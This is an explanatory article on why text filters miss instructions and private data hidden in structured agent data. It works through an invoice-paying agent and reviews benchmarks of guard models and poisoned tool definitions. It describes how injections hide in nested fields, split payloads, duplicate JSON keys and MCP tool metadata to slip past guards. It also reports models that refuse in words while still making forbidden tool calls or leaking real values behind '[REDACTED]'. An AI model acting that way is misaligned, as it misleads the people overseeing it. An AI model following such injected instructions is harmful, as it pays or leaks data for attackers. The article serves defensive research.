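# Text filters and structured agent data: what they miss and what can cover the gap

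## Tool calls, typed data and text filters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Most of the actions are calls to tools, which are functions that look up a record, schedule a payment or send an email. Agents and tools exchange much of their data in structured form: JSON objects (a text notation for named fields and lists), numbers, fixed choices, encoded strings and files. Companies that run agents often add guards, which are components that inspect an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Many guards are text filters designed mainly for prose, such as a user's request or a web page, so they may miss instructions or private data in a nested field, an encoded string or a number.

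### One turn of the agent loop

For example, an accounts agent at a company with many suppliers might have three tools, `get_invoice`, `schedule_payment` and `send_email`. An employee asks it to pay invoice 4417 if the company has approved it. The application sends the model this request, the developer's standing instructions (the system message) and a description of each tool. The model can reply in prose or with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it produces the name `get_invoice` and the arguments `{"invoice_id": 4417}`.

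At this point nothing has happened outside the model. It has only produced tokens, the word fragments, digits and punctuation marks that language models read and write, in a format the application can parse. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), points out that the application decides whether to run the function. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again with the whole history. If the result shows that the company has approved the invoice, the model may then request `schedule_payment`. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the employee instead of another call. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes it for tools that run in the customer's own application.

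The result of `get_invoice` is a record with seven fields. The supplier writes five of them.

| Field | Type | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | integer | the buyer's accounts software |
| `amount_cents` | integer | the supplier |
| `iban` | string that must fit the pattern of an international bank account number | the supplier |
| `status` | one of four choices: received, approved, disputed, paid | the buyer's accounts software |
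| `line_items` | nested array; each item has a description, a quantity and a unit price | the supplier |
| `notes` | free text | the supplier |
| `attachment` | PDF file | the supplier |

### How a typed record becomes text

In the accounts software, `amount_cents` is a typed value declared as an integer, so the software can add or compare it but cannot execute it as an instruction. The database also stores and returns `notes` without acting on its contents. These guarantees do not extend to the model. OpenAI's guide says that a tool result should typically be a string, in a format the developer chooses, and that the model "will interpret that string as needed". Anthropic's *Implement tool use* likewise requires developers to convert JSON objects, numbers and booleans (true-or-false values) to strings before returning them. The application then joins the whole conversation into a single prompt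 string at every iteration of the loop.

OpenAI (2025) documents the exact rendering for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. In the guide's weather example, the tool's reply is a message with the tool's name in the header and a line of JSON in the body, which gives a temperature of 20 and the value true for sunshine. Special tokens separate the header from the body and one message from the next. A library then converts everything into one list of integers. In a sample list that encodes a short exchange about 2 + 2, the digit 2 is token 17 and the digit 4 is token 19, and both appear among the tokens for the surrounding words. An invoice amount and a sentence in `notes` would reach the model in the same way. Only punctuation still marks the type, such as the quotation marks that surround a string but not an integer.

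The markers do carry some information about origin. According to the same guide, the model ranks messages by role when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant, and tool. If a command in an invoice conflicts with the employee's request, the model should therefore follow the request. But the model only tends to follow this ranking, and no separate program enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

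That title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an old weakness in web applications that lets text typed into a form run as a command in the database language SQL. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep any input out of the command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also traces many attacks on language models to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and calls this flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees about the cause and the resemblance but considers the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. David C argues that there may never be an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, because they only ever predict the next token.

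### Schemas and constrained decoding

A schema declares which fields a piece of data may have, and the type and range of each. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, which can also, for example, limit the length of an array, require a string to match a pattern, or restrict a value to a fixed list of choices (an enum), as with `status`. Tool definitions use schemas too. A definition of `schedule_payment` would give the tool's name, a prose description and a schema for its arguments, and the application includes the definition in the model's prompt.

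A schema that merely stands in the prompt influences the model's output without guaranteeing it, as OpenAI's gpt-oss guide warns. The guarantee comes from constrained decoding, i.e., generation restricted to outputs that fit the schema. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the procedure. At each step *t* the model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score, $z_t(v)$. A parser that has followed the output so far supplies the set $M_t$ of tokens that can still lead to a valid result. The decoder sets every other score to minus infinity before it converts scores into probabilities, so that

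$$p_t(v) = \frac{e^{z_t(v)}}{\sum_{u \in M_t} e^{z_t(u)}} \quad \text{for } v \in M_t, \qquad p_t(v) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose the model is filling in a `status` value and has just written the opening quotation mark. Only tokens that begin one of the four choices keep a probability above zero, and the set of allowed tokens changes again after the next token. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs an integer number of passengers. With the constraint on, the tool always receives the integer 2, never the string "2" or the word "two".

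How much of a schema the decoder enforces depends on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding frameworks on nearly 10,000 real-world schemas. The best framework supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The closed commercial engines mostly supported the fewest, but their outputs complied very reliably with the schemas they did accept, which suggests that their makers had implemented only the features they could guarantee. If a developer leaves OpenAI's strict setting unspecified and the schema does not meet its requirements, one of the company's two APIs falls back to best-effort generation and reports this in the response. A developer who relies on the pattern for `iban` would therefore need to check that it is being enforced.

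Correctly formed output can also have incorrect content. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% on a set of data-generation tasks but lowered the one-shot accuracy of another, Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5% to 35.0%. Geng and colleagues had found consistent gains of up to 4% on their tasks, so the effect seems to vary widely with the model and set-up. Neither study involved an attacker. The more basic limit for security is that a schema for `iban` accepts any well-formed account number, including a fraudster's.

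Constrained decoding also restricts only the model's output, so it doesn't check the invoice the model reads. The accounts software can validate the record on arrival, but any sentence is a valid value for `notes`. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing only enums and other fixed fields between workflow steps, to eliminate the free-form channels that attackers use to smuggle instructions or data. It adds that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk.

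### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Indirect prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that makes the model follow someone other than its user. NIST also recognises a direct form, in which the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. The direct form requires query access to the model, while the indirect form requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify a document, web page or other resource that the model will ingest at run time. A supplier has this control in the ordinary course of business when it fills in an invoice.

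David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction for the model to approve the application. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* quotes an earlier NCSC example that is closer to the accounts agent. A bank offers its customers an assistant based on a language model, and an attacker sends a customer a transaction with an injection hidden in the reference field. The bank's payment system handles the reference as an ordinary short string in a record.

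An injection can make the agent misuse a tool, e.g., by scheduling a payment that nobody asked for. It can also lead to exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent project emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. OpenAI's safety page gives the example of a data-lookup agent tricked by a prompt into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. The page adds that a model may leak private data even without an attacker, by passing a connected tool more than the user intended.

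Researchers and criminals are still working on such attacks. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, including through a browser agent and poisoned memory. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect-injection tools to target agents.

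### What the attacker can and cannot do

The threat model of Costa and colleagues fits the accounts agent well. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted places, and can observe the effects of certain tool calls. The attacker cannot see the model's queries and responses, and controls neither the user's messages nor the agent's configuration, which comprises the model, the system message and the tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues treat that configuration as trusted but also as public, so the defence may not depend on keeping it secret. (An agent that loads tool descriptions from third parties does not meet the assumption of trust.)

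In the case of invoice 4417, the attacker is a dishonest supplier or someone who has taken over an honest supplier's account. The five supplier-controlled fields are sources of untrusted data, and the company's mailbox and its records on other suppliers are sources of private data. `schedule_payment` and `send_email` are sinks, actions through which data can do harm or leave. The supplier can read any email the agent sends it and can see when a payment arrives and for how much, but cannot see the conversation between the employee and the agent.

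David C's rule of thumb for judging how bad a successful injection could be is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Here, a supplier could schedule payments from the company's account and send email in its name.

### Text filters and where they sit

Text filters use patterns, a trained classifier or a language model. A pattern filter looks for fixed strings or matches to regular expressions. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes a small sample filter that rejects a tool call if the argument named `text` contains the prefix of a secret key. The filter checks only that argument. Pattern filters generally struggle with injections because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. David C advises developers to be wary of any defence that relies on blocking known bad phrases.

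A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell suspicious text from harmless text. Some first convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and classify that. A developer can also use a language model as the filter and write the criterion in plain words. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a second model receives the user's message and an instruction to detect requests for mathematics homework help. It fills in a schema with a boolean and its reasoning, and the program halts the run if the boolean is true. The two approaches overlap in practice. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection in agents, gives a written filter prompt to Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, two language models built for moderation. Costa and colleagues regard such detection as heuristic, meaning that it can make an attack less likely to succeed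 but cannot rule one out.

Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* lists input, tool call, tool result and output as the four points in the loop where a guard can sit. In the accounts example, a guard on the input inspects the employee's request, which is the only text the supplier cannot alter under this threat model. The tool result is the earliest point at which a guard can catch an instruction in the invoice, before the model processes it. A guard on the tool call inspects the arguments of `schedule_payment` or `send_email` and is the last guard that can stop the action. A guard on the output checks the final answer, when the application may already have scheduled the payment and sent the email.

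Products cover these points unevenly. Sample code on the AWS security blog checks user messages, tool parameters and tool results. OpenAI's Guardrails library runs its injection detector before and after each tool call, but runs its other checks, including the personal-data check, only at the agent's input and output. Because the agent sends email through a tool call, the personal-data check would not inspect the email's body. Workflows with several agents can have larger gaps. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guards run only for the first agent in the chain, output guards only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guards only on the function tools to which a developer has attached them. For such workflows, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which for the accounts agent means next to `schedule_payment` and `send_email`.

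## What guards read when data is structured

A guard at the right point in the loop can still fail in three ways. Some of the data may never reach it. The data may arrive truncated, or flattened into plain text without the field names and types that gave it meaning. Or the guard may receive everything and still misjudge it. Ordinary engineering can fix the first two problems, but the third calls for a better guard or a control that doesn't depend on judging text.

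### Data that never reaches the guard

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filtering service for models hosted on AWS, requires each block of content submitted for a check to be either text or an image, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock*. It has no block type for a JSON object, a number or a PDF file. A second interface, `InvokeGuardrailChecks`, accepts only text for now, according to AWS's *Concepts*, although its format leaves room for images and documents later. It checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and 31 kinds of personal information. It returns scores without blocking anything, so the application has to decide how to act on them.

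The accounts application would have to turn an invoice record into text before either interface could check it. It would also have to extract the text of the PDF in `attachment`, or convert the pages to images for the interface that accepts images. If it skips this second step, the guard approves the invoice without checking its attachment.

A guard also has to be connected at the right places. Bedrock's standard arrangement checks the prompt before each model call and the model's response afterwards. Developers can tag the parts of a prompt that the guard should evaluate, for example to leave out a trusted system message, but careless tagging could also leave out the invoice. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that this arrangement doesn't check the parameters that the model chooses and the agent uses to run a tool. The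 post also warns that outside data can influence an agent before the model-level guard evaluates that data, and that agents can pass bad data to one another at the tool layer.

AWS's remedy is to add checks on messages, tool parameters and tool results as hooks, which are functions that the agent toolkit runs at fixed moments. Each hook can call a different Bedrock guard or run a local check, such as a regular expression or a schema validator. (AWS's AgentCore platform can also test tool calls against rules in the policy language Cedar, a different kind of control from a text filter.)

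Without such hooks, Bedrock, like OpenAI's Guardrails library, lets the body of an email reach `send_email` without a personal-data check, even if it contains another supplier's bank details.

### Data that arrives cut or flattened

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, set out what a guard needs in order to judge a proposed tool call. They write the guard as a function

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, \mathcal{T}),$$

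where $a_t$ is the action proposed at step *t*, $H_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results, $u$ is the user's request, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tool descriptions and $y_t$ is the verdict. A call to `schedule_payment` shows why the history and the request matter. The call is correct if the employee asked for that payment and harmful if a sentence in `notes` prompted it. The call itself may look the same in both cases.

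The sample code on the AWS blog passes much less to the guard. Before a tool call, it submits each top-level argument that is a string, one at a time, and skips numbers, booleans, and anything inside nested objects or lists. If `schedule_payment` takes a supplier number, an amount and an `iban`, the guard receives only the IBAN, without the field name, the amount or a request to compare it with. No text filter could tell from that string whether the payment is legitimate. The guard does receive the whole body of an email, because it is a single top-level string. After the call, the code joins the text blocks of the result and ignores other types of block. This is demonstration code, and AWS suggests adding schema validation and other checks, so these gaps are not limits of the service itself.

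Flattening can also remove information about where the data came from. `InvokeGuardrailChecks` accepts messages with the role of system, user or assistant, but has no role for tools. An application that submits the invoice must label it with one of these roles, although a supplier wrote most of it. Each message can hold at most ten blocks of text, so an invoice with thirty line items would need several messages, or the application could merge the items into longer strings and lose the boundaries between them.

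### Guards built for conversation

A guard that receives the whole step may still have been trained to detect the wrong thing. The moderation models Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard were trained on prompts and replies that contain harmful content. Mou and colleagues tested both on TS-Bench, a set of more than 7,000 individual agent steps labeled safe, controversial or unsafe. The steps come from three collections of agent runs. In AgentHarm, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. In AgentDojo, the user's request is harmless, but a tool result contains an injection meant to divert the agent. ASB (Agent Security Bench) contains both kinds of attack.

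On the AgentHarm steps, Llama Guard caught 81% of the unsafe actions and Qwen3Guard caught 85%. On the AgentDojo steps, they caught 22% and 1.7%, respectively. A payment to the wrong account contains no hate speech, violence or other content that a moderation model would flag as harmful.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Llama Guard, which flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but 54% of AgentDojo injections. It wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless cases on each. The 22% and 54% results for AgentDojo come from different set-ups, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Both are far below the model's performance on material closer to its training.

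Mou and colleagues then trained TS-Guard, a guard for tool calls. It writes a short analysis and judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to a third party's attack, and whether the action is safe. During reinforcement learning, each wrong judgment removes a third of the reward. On the AgentDojo steps, TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe steps and had an accuracy of 92%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model the team also used as a guard, caught every unsafe step but had an accuracy of only 56%, because it also flagged a large share of the harmless ones.

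Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, built a later guard, *StepGuard*, to reduce this kind of error through better training data. They generate a run in which an agent takes one unsafe action, keep everything before that action, and regenerate the rest twice. In one version the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it recognises the risk and completes the task safely. They add a separate, harmless run with the same tools. For the accounts agent, the guard would learn from the same poisoned invoice with different responses to it. It would also learn from an ordinary invoice that ends in a call to `schedule_payment`, so it could not succeed by treating the tool's name as a warning sign.

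StepGuard, a small language model with four billion parameters, reached 95.7% accuracy on the AgentDojo steps, against 91.7% for TS-Guard and 93.9% for GPT-5.4. Zheng and colleagues also placed it in front of a working agent on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related test. It reduced the average attack success rate by 77% relative to no guard, while the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. So specialised training helps a great deal, though nearly a quarter of the original attack success rate remains.

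### The same content in a different container

A message's format can matter as much as its content. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten small injection detectors on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables containing injections. A detector called Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 58% in emails and 4% in tables. PIGuard did almost as well on tables (94%) as on emails (96%).

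The harmless examples in this test were chat prompts, not harmless emails or tables. A detector could therefore have scored well on tables by flagging every one, and the results do not show how PIGuard would handle a large volume of ordinary invoices. The fall in Sentinel's recall does not depend on the harmless examples, but it may reflect differences between the emails and tables in content as well as layout.

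Mozilla.ai also had two general-purpose judge models check whether function calls were correct, which tests for malfunctions rather than attacks. The judges scored 0.38 and 0.09 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the weaker judge's score to 0.50, but its verdicts on the same data agreed only loosely between runs.

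Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tried to reduce this sensitivity through training. They produced five versions of each of 1,000 public safety cases: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a single-agent trace and a multi-agent trace. (A trace is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.) They then trained a very small Qwen3Guard model to represent all versions of a case similarly. The training also penalised the model for being more confident on one version than its performance on the others supported.

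Average F1 rose by 45 points on a 100-point scale across three benchmarks with formats or policies outside the training data, and by 57 points on one made of agent traces. Performance on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed. Because so little extra data raised the scores so much, the original guard probably struggled more with the format than with the harm, although two of the three benchmarks also required it to apply unfamiliar policies.

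The same experiments cast doubt on the common safeguard of letting a guard decide clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a person. Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, meaning its average confidence was far from its accuracy. Such a guard could approve a bad payment with high confidence, so no person would review it.

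### Does skill with structured data explain the failures?

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the ability that separates better guards from worse ones. They began with tool-use traces that five models had completed without error, and checked whether a particular fault could plausibly occur at each step. A program then edited the trace to introduce the fault, for example by inserting or deleting a JSON key, and cut the trace off at that point. A language model supplied some of the wording but did not make the structural edits. Each unsafe trace therefore has one known fault in a known place. The benchmark has more than 1,000 traces and covers twelve types of risk, including injections, leaks of private data and calls that do not fit the tool's schema.

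The 20 guards tested were 13 general-purpose models prompted to act as guards and seven specialised products or models. When they only had to label traces as safe or unsafe, their balanced accuracy ranged from about 46% to 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a guard's accuracy on unsafe traces and its accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing would score 50%.

Many general-purpose models flagged almost everything. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, flagged 99% of the unsafe traces and all of the harmless ones. Most of the open specialised guards, however, let nearly everything through. Llama Guard flagged every trace in which the agent gave a user's personal information to a tool that didn't need it, but only about 2% of traces with an injection in a tool result.

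Commercial guards did little better. Google Cloud's guard flagged 86% of unsafe traces and 80% of harmless ones. When given definitions of the risks, Bedrock's guard flagged 54% of unsafe traces and 36% of harmless ones, though the percentages suggest that it was tested on only a couple of dozen traces per category. The form of the question also mattered. When the guards had to choose between "benign" and four named kinds of risk, Qwen3-14B reached a balanced accuracy of 84%.

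To explain why the models differed, Chen and colleagues compared the models' results with their scores on other benchmarks. The Pearson correlation was 0.79 with a test of whether a model can spot false statements in text generated from structured records. It was 0.63 with a coding benchmark and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training. They conclude that the main bottleneck is parsing nested JSON, which a guard has to do before it can reason about malicious intent.

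The explanation is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it. A more capable model may be better at both tasks for some other reason. The choice of risks also accounts for part of the correlation. Seven of the twelve types are operational faults, such as an invented argument, a missing type or a deprecated tool, and a guard finds many of these by comparing a call with its definition, which is mostly a matter of reading structured data. The near-zero correlation with jailbreak resistance is more useful to a buyer, because a guard's score on jailbreak tests is evidently a poor predictor of how it will perform on tool calls.

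Accuracy stayed roughly level as traces grew to about 22,000 characters, and it was higher on traces with 15 or more steps than on traces with five. Trimming the history before passing it to a guard may save money, but these results give no reason to expect better verdicts.

### The same action written in different ways

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) uses a more direct test, which keeps the guard and the action fixed and changes only how the action is written. The reason for the test is that many coding agents have one general tool that runs Python code or shell commands, instead of a separate tool for each action. The action is then a string inside that tool's argument, so a payment would appear as a line of code instead of a JSON call to `schedule_payment`.

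For each step in the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench, a program rewrote the proposed action as a Python call and as a shell command, leaving the user's request, the history and the safety label unchanged. It parsed each new version back into a tool name and arguments and accepted it only if they matched the original exactly. All 6,764 steps that it could convert, including those from ASB, passed this check. Because the action had not changed, the original labels still applied.

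A guard may also change its verdict for trivial reasons, especially when a hosted model gives different answers to the same input. The experiment has two placebos to measure this. One adds a space after the action. The other leaves the action unchanged but adds the Python tool's definition to the tool list, because the rewritten versions need such a definition. Demirkiran and Ernstberger take the rate of changed verdicts under each rewriting and subtract the rate under the matching placebo.

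The table shows the effect on the 1,220 AgentDojo steps for the five specialised guards and two frontier models. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a guard blocks.

| Guard | False-positive rate, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 points | +47.1 points | +34.9 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
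| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under the shell form, TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless actions. Its false-positive rate rose by 38 points on ASB, which supplied part of TS-Guard's training data. Gemini's verdicts on AgentDojo did not change under either form.

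These large shifts are cases of over-blocking. Recall stayed level or rose for all four guards whose results shifted, and no guard in the study missed significantly more unsafe actions when the actions were written as Python or shell. An accounts agent behind TS-Guard would be more likely to have a legitimate payment refused than to send a fraudulent one. Those refusals are still a security problem if the company responds by loosening the guard or switching it off. The result is also limited evidence about deliberate evasion, because the rewritten actions follow one fixed style that nobody designed to deceive a guard.

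It is not clear why StepGuard held steady. It receives the action as a parsed record, but Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent do too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Its training on different actions in the same context may have helped. Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five specialised guards are too few to identify which property matters. They also note that Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were built to judge plans or whole runs, and performed poorly on single steps even before the rewriting.

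A parser of about forty lines removes the effect. It converts the Python or shell string back into the original JSON call, so the guard receives the same input as before. The conversion is exact because the program that wrote the strings used a reversible format. Real code written by an agent may contain loops, variables, several actions in one command, or values that exist only once the code runs, so there may be no single call to restore. A parser could recover the simple cases but would need a rule, such as refusal, for everything else.

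Demirkiran and Ernstberger also had a language model describe each action in one sentence of prose. The guards that accept free text changed few of their verdicts, at most three points more than under the placebo. The four guards that require a parsed record rejected every sentence as input, without judging the action.

### When the words and the call differ

Most agents in these tests write a short rationale before each call, and some guards rely on it. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the rationale from the AgentDojo steps, AgentDoG blocked 12 points more of the harmless actions, while Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3 points fewer. The rationale in those steps often repeats the injected instruction, which may explain why Claude blocked more harmless actions when it was included. On AgentHarm, removing the rationale lowered Gemini's recall by 4.4 points when the user's request was also withheld,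 but had no such effect when Gemini could read the request. This suggests that at least one guard infers intent partly from the agent's description of its actions.

That account can be misleading. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often a model refuses a request in words while making the forbidden tool call anyway. They tested six models in six regulated fields, including finance, with simulated tools and fictional private data. In this study the attacker is the user, who tries to jailbreak the agent, rather than a supplier who hides an instruction in a record. For an interaction *x*, their central measure is

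$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{T-safe}(x) \land \lnot\,\text{TC-safe}(x).$$

A run is T-safe if the final reply contains a refusal and no private data, and TC-safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. Fixed rules decide both, not another model's judgement. Across 17,420 test runs, all six models sometimes refused in text but still made a forbidden tool call. Even with an instruction in the system message to check that each action was authorised, 219 such cases remained.

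How often a textual refusal came with a forbidden tool call varied widely with the model and the prompt. When the system message encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 textual refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A text filter that checked only the final reply would find a refusal in each of these cases.

Cartagena and Teixeira also report that GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive values in its prose with placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" while the arguments of its tool calls contained the real values, including social security numbers and credentials. They report this only for GPT-5.2 and do not count how often it happened, so how common the failure is remains unknown. Clean prose is therefore no evidence that private data stayed inside the system, which is one reason to measure leakage on the network as well.

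The 219 cases should also be interpreted with care. The tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may have looked up the data, recognised the problem and then declined to reveal it. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the lookup as a violation, because in a real system the query would already have run. The simulated tools also return data without any of the access checks a company might have.

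A separate part of the experiment tested a program that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results. When the system message had no special safety instruction, the program reduced how often a run had a forbidden call that led to private data in the reply. The reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The program had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted the calls.

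## Instructions in nested fields and tool definitions

Any string in a JSON object can hold an instruction, and most objects have strings outside their obvious text fields. In the invoice record, every entry in `line_items` has a description that the supplier writes and the model reads, though a developer would probably check `notes` first. Key names, enum labels, default values and error messages are text too. An agent that loads tools from other companies also reads the descriptions and parameter names in those tools' definitions.

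### The invoice under two guards

Suppose a dishonest supplier writes an instruction in the description of the twelfth line item and an ordinary thank-you in the top-level `notes` field. A guard that reads only `notes` approves the record, and the instruction reaches the model.

A recursive guard starts at the outermost object, goes into each nested object and list, and checks every string it finds, including the twelfth description. It also needs to check keys. The accounts software fixes the names of the seven fields, but some systems let outsiders add custom attributes, and there the supplier would write both the key and the value. The guard needs to check the results of failed calls too, because a tool may return an error message in place of the record.

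Enum labels and default values come from the source of the schema, which for `status` is the buyer's own software. A schema from an outside source can contain much more text. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's limits for structured outputs, which allow 1,000 enum values in a schema and up to 15,000 characters of labels in a single large enum.

Even the recursive guard can miss a sentence that the supplier has split across several fields. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, calls this payload splitting and gives the example of an agent that screens CVs and combines fragments from different sections. Each fragment looks harmless to a guard that checks one string at a time, but the model receives them all together. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions a similar attack on tool definitions, ShareLock, which is spread across several tool descriptions.

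A guard can reduce this problem by judging both each node and the complete record in the form the model will receive. The extra length won't necessarily make the guard less accurate, since the guards in *TraceSafe* did no worse on long traces than on short ones. But if the fragments arrive in separate invoices, the guard also needs the earlier tool results.

### When parsers disagree

A recursive guard checks the nodes that its own parser produces, but another program may parse the same bytes differently. Designers of network intrusion detection systems met this problem in the 1990s. Such a system reassembles packets bound for another computer, so an attacker can send packets that the two machines put together differently. HTML sanitisers have long had the same weakness. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the general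 pattern, in which a defence inspects one representation of the data while the program behind it processes another.

Parsers can disagree in this way about JSON because its specification leaves some questions open. The security firm Bishop Fox names two, how to handle duplicate keys and how to represent numbers. If `amount_cents` appears twice in an invoice, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. The guard could then approve one amount while the payment software pays the other. A language model that receives the raw text gets both copies of a duplicated key, so it could receive a second `notes` value that the guard's parser had discarded.

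JSON parsers often disagree about the same input. seriot.ch (2016) published test files on which no two parsers behaved the same. Bishop Fox later tested 49 parsers, and the web-security company PortSwigger reported that every language had at least one with potentially risky behaviour. In 2026, Kivalo and Ginzboorg, in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the parser pairs they tested. They cite a 2017 flaw in the database CouchDB that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights through a duplicate key.

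Updating one library may help. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), Go's standard JSON parser keeps the last of any duplicate keys and ignores whether keys are upper or lower case, while version 2 does neither by default. But most of these behaviours are harmless in a single parser, as Bishop Fox's lead researcher pointed out, so nobody classifies them as flaws in that parser, and the company that combines the parsers has to find the problem.

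### Poisoned tool definitions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, lets an agent get tools from separate programs called servers. Each server supplies its own tool definitions when the agent connects, and the application adds them to the model's context.

If the company adds a third party's currency converter to the accounts agent, it can no longer trust every tool description. The converter's description could contain false rules about how to use `send_email`, and these could affect the agent even if it never called the converter. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) demonstrated this in three coding applications, where a misleading description could change the recipient of an email that another tool sent.

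An attacker can also place instructions outside a tool's description. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tested this in the code editor Cursor by altering one part of a definition at a time. Cursor rejected a definition with an instruction in the `type` field. When the instruction was in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow it, but Cursor blocked the resulting call. An instruction succeeded when it was in an invented extra field or in a parameter's name. A false error message from a tool with a clean definition also worked.

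These were single demonstrations on 2025 software, so they give no success rates. A client that rejected unknown fields would have stopped the extra field, but that check would not catch an instruction in a parameter name, which is free text in any schema.

### How often the attacks work

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions on 45 real MCP servers in *MCPTox*. They added a malicious tool to each server's list, sent the model a harmless request and checked whether it called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 20 model set-ups, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful attacks, at 46.7%, changed only an argument of a call the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks outright.

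An injection that works in a tool's result may fail in the tool's definition. Wang and colleagues moved injections from an older benchmark of tool results into tool descriptions, where they succeeded 0.1% of the time against one Qwen3 model, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. A low attack success rate on ordinary injection tests is therefore weak evidence that a model resists poisoned definitions.

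*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several locations for injected instructions, using ten models and real tools. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Where the attack sits | Average of ten models | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 20% | 67% | 49% |
| Parameter that asks for information the tool does not need | 77% | 94% | 99% |
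| Tool result that impersonates the user | 46% | 47% | 0.3% |
| False error message | 39% | 66% | 1.3% |
| Data that a harmless tool retrieves | 20% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a false error message, but it followed nearly half of the poisoned descriptions and nearly always filled in the unnecessary parameter. This last attack needs no instruction. The schema includes a field for private information and the model fills it in, so a filter that looks for commands would find none.

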